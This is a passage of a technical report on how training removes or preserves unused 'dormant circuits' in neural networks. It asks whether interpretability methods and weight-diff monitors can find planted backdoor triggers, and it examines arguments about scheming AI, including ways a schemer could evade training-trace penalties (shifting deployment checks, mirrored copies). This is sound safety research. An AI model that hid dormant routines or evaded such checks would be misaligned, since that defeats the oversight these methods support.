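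Chen and colleagues looked for this in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They found large groups of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent units, and so did longer training at a high rate, even after the loss had stopped improving. Changing the batch size had less consistent effects. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) likewise reports that stronger label noise left a larger number of nearly identical pairs of units in small networks trained to imitate another network.

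*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) reports that units merge in discrete steps, and that whole groups can merge at once when a network's symmetries are nested. Ramachandran and Sra observed the expected sequence of merges in small classifiers and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. With AdamW, weight decay also drove the merging, which suggests the effect isn't limited to plain stochastic gradient descent.

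Gradient noise can merge two different circuits into exact duplicates, which reduces the number of independent parameters but not the number of units. It simplifies machinery that is active but only slightly useful. It has no effect on a ReLU circuit that is inactive by a margin on all the training data, because that circuit's gradient is zero on every example, so only weight decay acts on it.

The theory that connects noise to λ most directly assumes a different kind of noise, with equal strength in every direction. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how training with this noise moves among settings that all have zero loss. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero when either parameter is zero. A learner that starts with x₂ = 0, where λ is 1/2, drifts along that line until x₁ reaches zero, then stays on the line x₁ = 0, where λ is 1/4.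 The analysis suggests that, in general, training moves toward regions with lower λ and becomes trapped there.

Larsson describes the likely limiting motion but doesn't prove that training converges to it. The analysis also requires a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Weight decay adds a steady pull toward smaller weights within the zero-loss set.

Real gradient noise can affect solutions with the same λ differently. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained linear networks to copy their input. Each layer adds its output to its own input, so the simplest solution is to set all the weights to zero. With two layers, the first can also transform the input in any reversible way as long as the second undoes it. Every such solution has the same loss and λ, as in the earlier copying network.

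With a single input, the layers multiply by a and b, and ab must be 1. The average squared size of the gradient is then 4(a² + 1/a²), which is smallest when a is 1 or −1. Training quickly reached a solution with ab = 1, then drifted slowly along the curve to one of those two points. It drifted because taking finite steps on random batches acts, to a first approximation, like adding a small penalty on the squared gradient.

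With more inputs, this penalty can preserve pointless machinery. If the labels for two coordinates have noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the preferred first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1.12 and the second by 0.80, and the second layer reverses both changes. Weight decay brought such factors closer to 1 but didn't generally bring them all the way there. When Arditi and colleagues instead wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, all the weights fell to zero even without decay, because the gradient noise vanishes at zero. So whether training removes surplus machinery can depend on how the network represents its weights, even when it can compute the same set of functions.

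### Interference

An idle circuit can still affect a network's output. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so circuits share neurons and interfere slightly with one another. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have an overlap of about 0.03. Suppose a circuit detects a trigger along one direction and copies whatever it reads there to the output. An ordinary feature of strength 1 along another direction then adds an error of about 0.03, which raises the squared error by about 0.001. Over a million examples, this adds up to about 1,000, far more than the 7 nats that an ordinary pinned parameter adds.

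Gradient descent will reduce an error of this size, but it can do so without destroying the circuit. Adding a threshold may be enough. If ten ordinary features are active at once, their combined disturbance is typically about 0.1, so a ReLU unit with a threshold of 0.5 would let the disturbance through on only about one in 3.5 million inputs. Training could also shrink the circuit's weights or turn its trigger direction away from the common features. All three changes lower the loss, and once the disturbance is gone, gradient descent has no remaining error to correct here.

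Interference is therefore most likely to damage circuits that have weak gates or share crowded neurons. It may also explain why some unused abilities fade faster than they would from weight decay alone, since training on new tasks changes the shared neurons whether or not this disrupts the old circuit.

### When training removes machinery

The best-known case is grokking, the delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition. They found that a general circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. In a final phase they called cleanup, weight decay removed the memorized answers and test performance improved sharply.

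*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes the same change as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a general one with a lower LLC. Its formula for shallow networks counts only distinct, nonzero units, so merging units or setting them to zero lowers the predicted LLC. The paper separates the question of which solution has higher posterior probability from the question of when training reaches it. The usual theory describes what happens as the dataset grows, whereas in grokking the dataset is fixed and only training time increases.

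Cleanup is weaker evidence about dormant circuits than it may seem. The memorized answers affected the output on training inputs throughout, so the gradient could help remove them once the general circuit made them unnecessary. Grokking experiments also often use much stronger weight decay than language models do. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the half-life of an unused weight is about 690 steps rather than 23,000.

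Training can also discard a solution that works. Liam Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025 that small transformers trained to fit lines to examples in their input could first learn a general method, then replace it with one specialized to the tasks in their training data. The later solution is more complex, but it displaces the first because it has a lower loss on the training data. This follows from the trade-off between loss and complexity and doesn't require any pressure against unused machinery.

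### When it doesn't

However, behaviors that researchers have deliberately trained into language models can survive later training that never includes their triggers. We shouldn't expect weight decay to remove them when the later training is short, because a thousand steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate barely change a dormant circuit. Their survival is much weaker evidence that a circuit would persist if it went dormant early in a long training run.

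An experiment could distinguish between the explanations for fading. One could plant a circuit with a known trigger, continue training on data without the trigger, and measure the circuit's response to the trigger at regular intervals. If weight decay is the main cause, doubling the decay strength should halve the circuit's half-life, and the response should fade even if the new data differ from the old only in lacking the trigger. If interference is the main cause, decay strength should matter little, and the circuit should fade faster when the new task heavily uses the same neurons.

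## Can interpretability methods based on degeneracy see dormant circuits?

If dormant circuits can survive training, people examining a trained network will want to find them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes from its weights and its activations, the values its units take on a given input. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this is hard partly because many parameters play no role in the computation. They propose rewriting the network without those parameters. They conjecture that a description free of all such parameters, accurate to within a chosen tolerance, would need only as many numbers as the effective parameter count.

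Some slack is obvious from a network's design. For example, one pair of matrices in an attention head affects the output only through their product. If the head compresses 768 numbers to 64 and expands them again, the two matrices hold 98,304 weights, but there are 4,096 independent ways to change them together without changing the product. Slack that training creates is harder to find.

### Three sources of degeneracy

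Activations can depend linearly on one another. Suppose that in some layer the third activation equals the sum of the first two on every training input. Raising a next-layer neuron's weights on the first two by any amount t and lowering its weight on the third by t then leaves its input unchanged. If the layer feeds 512 neurons, t can differ for each one, so this dependence creates 512 free directions in weight space. These directions don't interact, so together they lower the effective parameter count by the full 512. An approximate dependence is enough. At a loss tolerance of ε, a combination of activations counts as zero if its root-mean-square size is below about √ε.

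Gradients can also depend on one another. A neuron's gradient here is how much the output would change if the neuron's input changed slightly. In the simplest case, the gradient is zero on every training input because nothing later in the network uses the neuron. If 512 neurons feed into it, all 512 incoming weights appear to be free. But gradients describe only small changes, so this count of free weights can be too high. Take the smooth unit from the earlier example, with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, all zero. Its activation is always zero, which frees the 10 outgoing weights, and its gradient is always zero, which seems to free the 100 incoming ones. That would leave no effective parameters, but the product rule gives λ = 5, or an effective count of 10.

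The third source is a group of ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same training inputs. A ReLU neuron passes its input on unchanged while it is on, so a synchronized group acts as a linear layer that is either on or off as a whole. You can mix the neurons' incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. This gives a group of k neurons k² free directions, if the neurons' inputs are linearly independent. Ten synchronized neurons have 100, compared with the 10 that ordinary rescaling gives if each fires on different inputs. Similarly, two attention heads of dimension 64 that always attend to the same positions gain 8,192 extra free directions. Adding up the counts from different sources may count some directions twice.

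### The Interaction Basis

The Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues propose in the same paper, describes each layer in coordinates that leave out the slack from dependent activations and dependent gradients. The method first records the layer's activations on a dataset and computes their principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which they vary. It drops the directions with no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in each remaining direction, rotates the coordinates to separate strong responses from weak ones, and drops directions that produce no response. It does not remove the slack from synchronized neurons.

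Its successor, the Local Interaction Basis, measures the response of the next layer instead of the final output, which takes less computation. It works backward from the output, keeping only the directions in each layer that affect something it has kept in the next.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues compared these coordinates with ordinary principal components in five small transformers trained on modular addition. Across the five networks, the principal components of the middle layer included about 14 directions that did not affect the output, while the new coordinates included 3. The new coordinates also needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three.

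The method's clearest success was in a small image classifier, where it found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the direction represents the difference between animals and vehicles.

The method brought little improvement on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections while raising the loss by no more than 0.1, but principal components did almost as well. Only the first four directions had a clear meaning, which was a word's position in the text. The results may be poor because the method allows a layer no more features than it has dimensions, whereas language models may represent many more.

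### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition does not have this limit. It tries to express the network's parameters as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for any single input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It takes a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction of a layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. A second network predicts how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then shrinks the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random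 amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

Random tests can miss harmful combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the most damaging ones in a language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972, with about 205 needed at any one position in a text. Randomly shrinking the unimportant pieces raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84. The decomposition did worse on the adversarial test, where the outputs diverged from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and by 40 after 320 steps. So pieces the method labels unimportant can still matter a great deal in some combinations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, puts the largest demonstrations so far at about 100 million parameters, which is tiny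 by current standards.

Loss landscape decomposition, from *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, works with gradients instead. For each input, it takes the difference between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input, and computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then looks for a set of parameter directions such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one pair. In a toy network trained to output mixtures of ten inputs, it found one direction per input, and the mixing coefficients read from these directions closely matched the true ones (R² of 0.92). For one attention layer of a small model trained on children's stories, 100 directions left a reconstruction error of 40%, but most of the directions had a recognizable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank".

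### What counts as doing nothing

Each of these methods uses a dataset to identify which parts of a network do nothing. Consider two ReLU units from earlier examples, both with a bias of −4. One is true waste because its weighted input can never exceed 3, while the other is part of a dormant circuit because its weighted input reaches 5 when a trigger appears. On data without the trigger, both units have zero activation and zero gradient on every example. The Interaction Basis therefore drops both, parameter decomposition has no basis for assigning importance to either, and loss landscape decomposition has no gradient to reconstruct. Making these methods more precise would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two units.

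A trigger detector's weights can also lie in a direction that a dependence between activations leaves free. Suppose the third activation equals the sum of the first two on ordinary text but exceeds it by 1 when the trigger appears. A neuron that subtracts the first two from the third then receives 0 on ordinary text and 1 on the trigger. The weights that make it a detector lie exactly along one of the 512 directions that the count treats as free. Similarly, two neurons that are synchronized on ordinary text may stop being synchronized on the trigger.

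Bushnaq and colleagues raise the concern that supposedly free weights could affect the output on unfamiliar inputs. They reply that weight decay pushes such weights toward zero, so a trained network should ignore variation it never saw in training. Given the earlier half-life calculation, this is a good reply for circuits that went dormant early in a long training run, but not for those that did so near the end or during short fine-tuning.

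In the adversarial method, machinery that no example needs ends up either in pieces that count as unused or in the remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. The remainder has zero importance by definition. A piece counts as used only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a piece that was essential at only one position in every two million would count as unused.

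The description can also leave out some backup circuits. If either of two circuits can do a job alone, the method can label one important and the other unimportant, and the output will still be preserved in every test the method permits. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, warn that the method could miss redundant mechanisms in this way and consider the problem far from settled.

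Machinery that a network uses only on a narrow range of inputs can also look like waste. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked the weight directions of a 7-billion-parameter language model by how sharply the loss curves along them, averaged over about 20 million tokens. Their estimate combines statistics of activations and gradients, much as the Interaction Basis does. At one layer, the flatter half of the directions responded about 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. Removing flat directions suppressed the recitation of memorized text, as intended, but it also consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall, while logical reasoning held up. This intervention was much coarser than removing only directions with no effect at all, but it is direct evidence that a direction can matter little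 on average and still be needed for a particular ability.

### Using a second dataset

The same methods can find a dormant circuit if the data activate it often enough. The trigger unit above outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the unit's root-mean-square activation is 0.001. At a loss tolerance of 0.0001 the cutoff is about 0.01, so the methods miss the unit. If half of the inputs contain the trigger, the root-mean-square activation is 0.71 and the methods find it.

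Vigouroux and Sharkey show how much the choice of data matters, though with ordinary abilities rather than hidden ones. Their method decomposes only the machinery the network uses on a chosen dataset and leaves everything else in the remainder. They applied it to the 67-million-parameter model with a dataset of CSS, the code that styles web pages, and found 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972 for the full decomposition. A network built from these pieces alone predicted CSS roughly as well as the original did, but on English text it tended to predict the word "the". The machinery for English was in the remainder, along with any true waste in the network. Someone who saw only the CSS pieces could not tell that the model could write English.

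They also decomposed the model for two short prompts, the standard lines of Python that import numpy and pandas. The joint decomposition had 77 pieces. Of these, 18 matched pieces found with the numpy prompt alone, 19 matched pieces found with the pandas prompt alone, and 32 seemed to serve both. Adding the pandas prompt therefore revealed about 19 pieces that could not be seen with the numpy prompt alone.

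To find a dormant circuit this way, you need to know roughly what activates it, but not how it works or what it does. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves differently after a certain date can write many prompts that mention later dates, and some will probably activate the circuit. An arbitrary trigger phrase is much harder to guess, because this model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token phrases. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits* suggests using pairs of inputs chosen to isolate a behavior, which would make the search more efficient, but at least one input in each pair has to produce the behavior.

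Broader data are more likely to activate some dormant circuits than others. A large and varied dataset would probably activate a circuit for an obscure programming language, because some of the data would contain that language. It would probably not activate a circuit that responds only to a phrase someone chose because it never occurs in ordinary text.

### Do weight-based methods lessen the problem?

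Interpretability methods based on degeneracy can see dormant circuits to some extent, because they keep the part of the weights they fail to explain. Many other interpretability methods describe a network's activations with a learned dictionary of features. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that such a dictionary will have no feature for a trigger unless a sizable share of its training data contains the trigger. In a parameter decomposition, by contrast, the pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, so a dormant circuit is still there to examine.

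However, the two kinds of method are more similar than they sound. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder, a standard tool for describing activations, can be written as a parameter decomposition. Both use data to determine which parts matter.

One could use the remainder to detect dormant circuits by running the network on each new input with and without it, and flagging any input where the two outputs differ greatly. This would catch a dormant circuit the first time it acted, provided the decomposition had left that circuit in the remainder. It would also flag any harmless ability that the original dataset didn't cover, such as English in the case of the CSS pieces.

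Finding the circuit before it acts requires a way to distinguish dormant machinery from waste without using data. This is sometimes easy for a single unit, such as the one above whose weighted input can never exceed 3. But if some possible input could switch a unit on, the unit may belong to a dormant circuit or may just be a spare with random weights. In deeper layers, limits on a unit's input quickly become too loose to be useful because they have to allow for every possible behavior of the earlier layers.

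Dormant circuits are easier to detect when an earlier version of the network is available. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the weights of a base model from those of a fine-tuned one, which removes what the two have in common, including most of the unused and redundant machinery. They then find the directions in which the weights changed most and watch for unusual activity along them. In nine setups with planted triggers, this method flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered responses without needing examples of the trigger in advance, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. When they applied it without subtracting the base model's weights, detection ranged from perfect for some models to nearly random for others.

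This kind of monitoring detects a trigger when somebody uses it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, quotes *Watch the Weights* as stating that its method "can only detect behaviors that appear in the calibration data." This limit presumably applies to audits done before anyone uses the trigger, since the monitor did flag triggers absent from its calibration data. Khilar finds that, given a trusted base model and several clean fine-tuned versions, the weights of small models can reveal part of a trigger in advance, though not reliably.

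Both approaches require a version of the network from before the circuit existed. This is realistic if the circuit appeared during fine-tuning. If it formed during the original training, the only earlier versions are unfinished checkpoints, and the difference between a checkpoint and the final network includes everything else the network learned in between.

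## Does the extra reasoning a deceptive model needs count against it?

Hidden machinery would be most dangerous in a schemer, a model that behaves well in training to gain power or protect its own goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. A schemer and an honest model can give the same outputs throughout training and so have the same loss. Complexity then determines which one a Bayesian learner favors, and a schemer seems to need reasoning that an honest model doesn't need.

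### The argument from extra machinery

An honest model could just do the task, but a schemer has to know that it is a model in training and roughly how training works (situational awareness). It also needs goals that extend beyond the training episode, the stretch of activity over which training measures performance. It then has to work out that behaving well now will serve those goals later, and keep checking whether the time to act on them has come.

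When Carlsmith considers only the finished model, his main argument against schemers is that they need this extra reasoning. But schemers may have an advantage in simplicity, because many different goals would motivate scheming and training could settle on a simple one. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of the extra reasoning "substantially outweigh" this advantage.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

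David Wheaton, who puts the chance of scheming by default below 1%, argues that gradient descent would have trouble building the machinery for it. Scheming requires both situational awareness and long-term goals. If a model has neither, a little more of one brings no benefit, so the gradient doesn't point toward it. Wheaton also expects models to learn what their developers want from ordinary text before they develop long-term goals. Training could then direct the model toward what the developers want.

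The point about gradients holds if the benefit of scheming behaves like a product. Suppose scheming improves performance by ab, where a is situational awareness and b is the reach of the model's goals. The slope with respect to a is then b, so a small increase in a doesn't improve performance while b is zero. But it does once b has grown for some other reason, and Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to train models on long-horizon tasks, which could increase b. Wheaton's argument is therefore strongest for models trained only to predict text.

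### Most of the machinery may already be there

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger reaches the opposite conclusion, that deception is "the default outcome of machine learning." Hubinger assumes that training tasks will eventually be so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a gold coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right edge of the screen. Moving the coin around fixes that, and with enough such variation, any successful model would have to understand the real aim.

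Hubinger argues that by that point the deceptive model "fully understands what you want, it just doesn't care about it intrinsically." The honest model has the same understanding, so this knowledge adds equal complexity to both models and doesn't affect which one is simpler.

A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay applies the same argument to reasoning. Most networks can't plan far ahead or deceive effectively, but a forecast about powerful AI already assumes a network that can. This is a good reply for the ability to plan, but it doesn't cover the habit of applying that ability to one's own training, which a capable model might lack.

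Carlsmith estimates how much goals could differ in complexity. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters. A schemer needs those concepts too, so the only difference can be in the number of parameters needed to turn one of them into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, picking out one takes 50 bits on average. At one bit per parameter, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that the differences in simplicity "may be quite small."

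These differences are small as a share of the network, but Bayesian posterior odds depend on their absolute size. Fifty bits change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. If the 50 parameters are pinned in the sense of singular learning theory, they add 345 nats at a million examples, changing the odds by a factor of about 10^150. A schemer's goal could therefore have a large advantage in the posterior even if it takes up almost none of the network.

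The same arithmetic supports Carlsmith's guess about the extra reasoning. At a billion examples, 50 pinned parameters add 518 nats, and a loss higher by 0.0000005 nats per example adds about as much. If the extra reasoning interferes with the task even slightly, the increase in loss should outweigh any reduction in complexity from a simpler goal. The comparison is hard only if the schemer performs exactly as well as the honest model.

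### What each part adds

"Scheming machinery" covers several kinds of parts, and the cost rules treat them very differently. The figures below assume a million training examples, so each pinned weight adds 6.9 nats. The weight counts are made up, except in the first row, which uses Carlsmith's upper limit for a concept.

| Part of the schemer | Added to λ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of training, built only for scheming (1,000,000 pinned weights) | 500,000 | 6.9 million nats |
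| The same knowledge, already used for prediction, with 20 new connections | 10 | 138 nats |
| Reasoning whose details affect the output in training (1,000 pinned weights) | 500 | 6,908 nats |
| Reasoning that always reaches the same verdict by a wide margin (1,000 weights that each need the right sign) | 0 | 693 nats, once |
| A separate routine for use after deployment (50 weights, each in the right 1% of its range) | 0 | 230 nats, once |
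| Harmful behavior from machinery already in use | 0 | 0 nats |

Language models learn to predict text about AI systems, their training and their possible misbehavior. Training constrains the weights that store this knowledge whether or not the model schemes. Scheming adds only the connections that carry the knowledge to where the model decides what to do, and any extra precision those connections require. This removes the largest source of added complexity from the argument against schemers.

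If a deceptive model's extra reasoning runs on every training input and its details shape the output, every weight that must hold its value adds the full ½ log n. The reasoning is then favored only if it lowers the loss enough to offset this. It might do so in a model whose goal conflicts with the task, because deciding to do the task anyway would improve the model's performance. But an honest model with the same loss and no such reasoning would still have a lower λ.

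The reasoning may also always lead to the same conclusion in training, which is to behave well. Its weights can then vary as long as the conclusion stays the same. They add nothing to λ if the margin is wide, as it is for a ReLU unit that is far from switching on. The reasoning still carries a fixed penalty, because a network could leave it out, keep only the conclusion and give the same outputs. In the example, this penalty is 693 nats, however much data there is. It shrinks if the deceptive model uses a general planning circuit that other tasks require anyway, because then only the connection to that circuit is extra.

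Models that reason in writing before they answer may need even fewer new weights to scheme, since a general ability to write arguments can produce the scheming argument too. Scheming then mostly makes the reasoning longer. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a forum post, guesses that this added length doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. The post predicts that if a model started out with a short passage of scheming at the top of its written reasoning, training would not remove it, even with a mild penalty on length. This is a prediction rather than a result, but λ gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it measures how tightly training pins the weights, not how long the model runs.

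A schemer behaves well in training whatever its exact goal, as long as that goal motivates scheming. Carlsmith notes that the goal might therefore "float around" during training, and credits this objection to Katja Grace. In the terms of singular learning theory, the weights that specify the goal become free directions within this range of goals. An honest model's goal weights are constrained, because changing its goal would change its behavior.

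The schemer's λ is higher than the honest model's by (r − k)/2, where r is the number of extra pinned weights the schemer needs for its reasoning and k is the number of goal weights that are free in the schemer but pinned in the honest model. With r = 20 and k = 5, the difference is 7.5, or 104 nats. If r were smaller than k, the schemer would have the lower λ.

There are two reasons to think k is small. First, a schemer still has to aim at whatever training rewards, as a means to its own ends, and the weights that hold this aim are as constrained as those that hold the honest model's goal. Second, Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will store a goal apart from the machinery that pursues it, because keeping that machinery general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of capacity. If the goal is spread across many habits that training uses all the time, there is no separate set of weights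 that could be free to vary.

A routine that would run only after deployment is a dormant circuit during training, so training on the data neither builds it nor constrains its weights. Its presence in a network would need another explanation.

The model may have used the circuit earlier in training and stopped too late for weight decay to remove it. Text prediction is an obvious source of such circuits, because a model that predicts a story about a deceptive AI has to represent how that AI would act. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether such text matters by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the content about AI systems. The researchers found that this content shaped how aligned the resulting models were, and they call the harmful case "self-fulfilling misalignment." A model can therefore acquire a tendency from text that describes a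 behavior, without ever being rewarded for that behavior.

The other explanation is generalization from circuits that are still in use. A comment on *Training Trace Priors*, a forum post discussed below, gives a harmless example. A model trained to add pairs of single digits, always with the smaller number first, later answers 12 when asked for 10 + 2. It has never seen such a problem, but no new part of the network needs to switch on. A model that plans well in training might likewise plan a harmful action when it first has the opportunity. A preference for simplicity would not count against this model, because the harmful behavior needs no extra machinery. This seems to be the most serious gap in the argument, because the more general a model's abilities are, the less it needs separate parts for harmful behavior.

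### What counting can show

Many parameter settings fit a network's training data but behave differently on other inputs. The counting argument for scheming starts from a similar observation. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to perform well, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to do so. In this sense there are more possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

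Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the training data. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks do generalize. They do so even though they can represent functions that generalize badly. Researchers have produced image classifiers with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53% by rewarding failure on held-out images. Guessing gives 50%, and ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

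They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome equal probability unless there is a reason not to. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A May 2026 forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

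Carlsmith replied that evidence about overfitting doesn't settle the question of scheming. If a man ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, Chinese food is a reasonable guess when we know nothing about his tastes. Learning that he recently played golf, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much. To rule out schemers, we would have to identify the property that makes training favor networks that generalize, then show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but that leaves open the original question of whether schemers are simple.

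Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count programs. Suppose that, among the 100-bit programs from the start of this report, a general rule for addition takes 60 bits, while a table of the training answers takes 80 and leaves the other 20 to determine the answers to all other problems. Then 2^40 programs implement the rule and 2^20 implement the tables, however many different functions the tables compute. The rule has about a million times as many programs. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization, and the example about overfitting no longer refutes it.

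Counted this way, though, the argument for scheming is inconclusive, because leaving the goal open saves bits but specifying the reasoning uses them. Suppose that half of Carlsmith's 2^50 possible goals would motivate scheming and only one would make the model honest. Scheming then has an advantage of 49 bits, or 34 nats. If the reasoning needs 20 weights with the right sign, it uses 14 nats, and scheming is still favored. If it needs 1,000, it uses 693 nats, and honesty is strongly favored. Counting goals can't show which is favored without an estimate of how much machinery the reasoning needs, and nobody has that estimate for a real network.

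### Measuring by volume

For neural networks, the natural counterpart of counting programs is measuring volume in parameter space. This removes some of the arbitrariness in Bertrand's paradox, because training starts with weights drawn at random from a known distribution. It also correctly accounts for a network's freedom on unfamiliar inputs. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Belrose, found that some pixels were never used in a set of handwritten digits. The weights leading from those pixels can take any value, so the volume around a trained network is infinite under a uniform measure. They use the initialization distribution instead, under which a free weight contributes a factor of one to the volume.

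The paper's overfitted networks were "poisoned" networks, which fail on held-out images, and they had smaller volumes than ordinary networks. The difference showed up even on clean training images, where the two kinds of network behaved alike. This fits Skalse's explanation of why networks generalize. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming.

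A schemer would be much harder to detect than a poisoned network because it does well on ordinary inputs, whereas the poisoned networks fail on ordinary images. A dormant routine doesn't change the volume measured on ordinary inputs. The volume estimate would also have to be very precise. For the small language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing the trained network at random as one in 10^360,000,000. The 230 nats for a 50-weight routine correspond to a factor of 10^100, so even on data that exercised the routine, detecting it would require an exponent accurate to about one part in 3.6 million.

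Volume also doesn't determine what training selects. *Counting arguments in AI safety* points out that most possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably not produce legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. It accepts counts as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how training works. That seems a fairer conclusion than the one in Belrose and Pope's title. A volume under the initialization distribution is much closer to real training than a count of imaginable goals, but no one has measured it for schemers.

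### Penalizing parts that training never exercises

If the data don't penalize a dormant routine, developers could add a penalty themselves. Adam Jermyn proposed this in *Training Trace Priors* (2022) for Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each output 0 or 1. Developers would record every gate's output on the training data and penalize circuits in which some gates almost always give the same output. A routine for defecting after deployment would contain such gates, because developers would have noticed and corrected it if it had run during training.

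The simplest version favors gates that output 0 and 1 equally often. This would also penalize useful parts, such as a circuit for recognizing dogs in a dataset that consists mostly of cats. Jermyn therefore prefers a version that only requires each gate to have produced each output at least q times in N training examples. With q = 100 and N = 1,000,000, a gate passes if it gives its rarer output on at least one example in 10,000. That threshold would spare most rare circuits worth having. In the earlier example, a 50-parameter circuit that saves one nat per use needed about 130 uses to break even, which is more than the 100 required here.

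This penalty supplies what λ leaves out, a cost for parts that never affect the output. But a schemer can get around it in several ways:

- The check for deployment could happen in a different place for each input, so that no single gate is always off. Jermyn considers this a very big problem, since it takes only a few extra bits of complexity. It could even come about without any intent to hide, in a network that works like an interpreter and runs the same instruction at different points depending on the input.
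- A network could contain a mirrored copy of itself and choose between the two at random, so that every gate is on half of the time. This doubles the size of the circuit, so a penalty on size would discourage it.
- Harmful behavior could come from circuits that training uses constantly, as in the addition example. The penalty has nothing to act on in that case.

One commenter adds that the penalty might stop working before deception is possible. A randomly initialized network violates the requirement, so training first has to find a way to satisfy it. Once training finds one, honest and deceptive circuits can both use it. Jermyn concedes that moving from Boolean circuits to neural networks is far from simple.

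Another commenter asked whether ordinary weight decay would remove the check. Jermyn replied that a check that moves around would involve weights that are also useful for other things, and decay doesn't remove those. The commenter doubted that training would produce anything so elaborate without a reason. That is a fair objection to the deliberate version of the trick but a weaker one to the interpreter.

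Later posts extended the idea without solving these problems. *Multigate Priors* looks at several gates at a time, which would expose a mirrored copy, but notes that such measures can miss states that never occur in training. It compares the task to fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program unusual inputs to run code that normal use doesn't reach. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* compares the penalty with a preference for fast programs and finds that both favor storing a constant result over recomputing it. That preference would count against a schemer that repeats the same reasoning to the same verdict on every training input. Jermyn estimates that the priors proposed so far provide only a few bits of pressure away from deception.

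### What singular learning theorists say about deception

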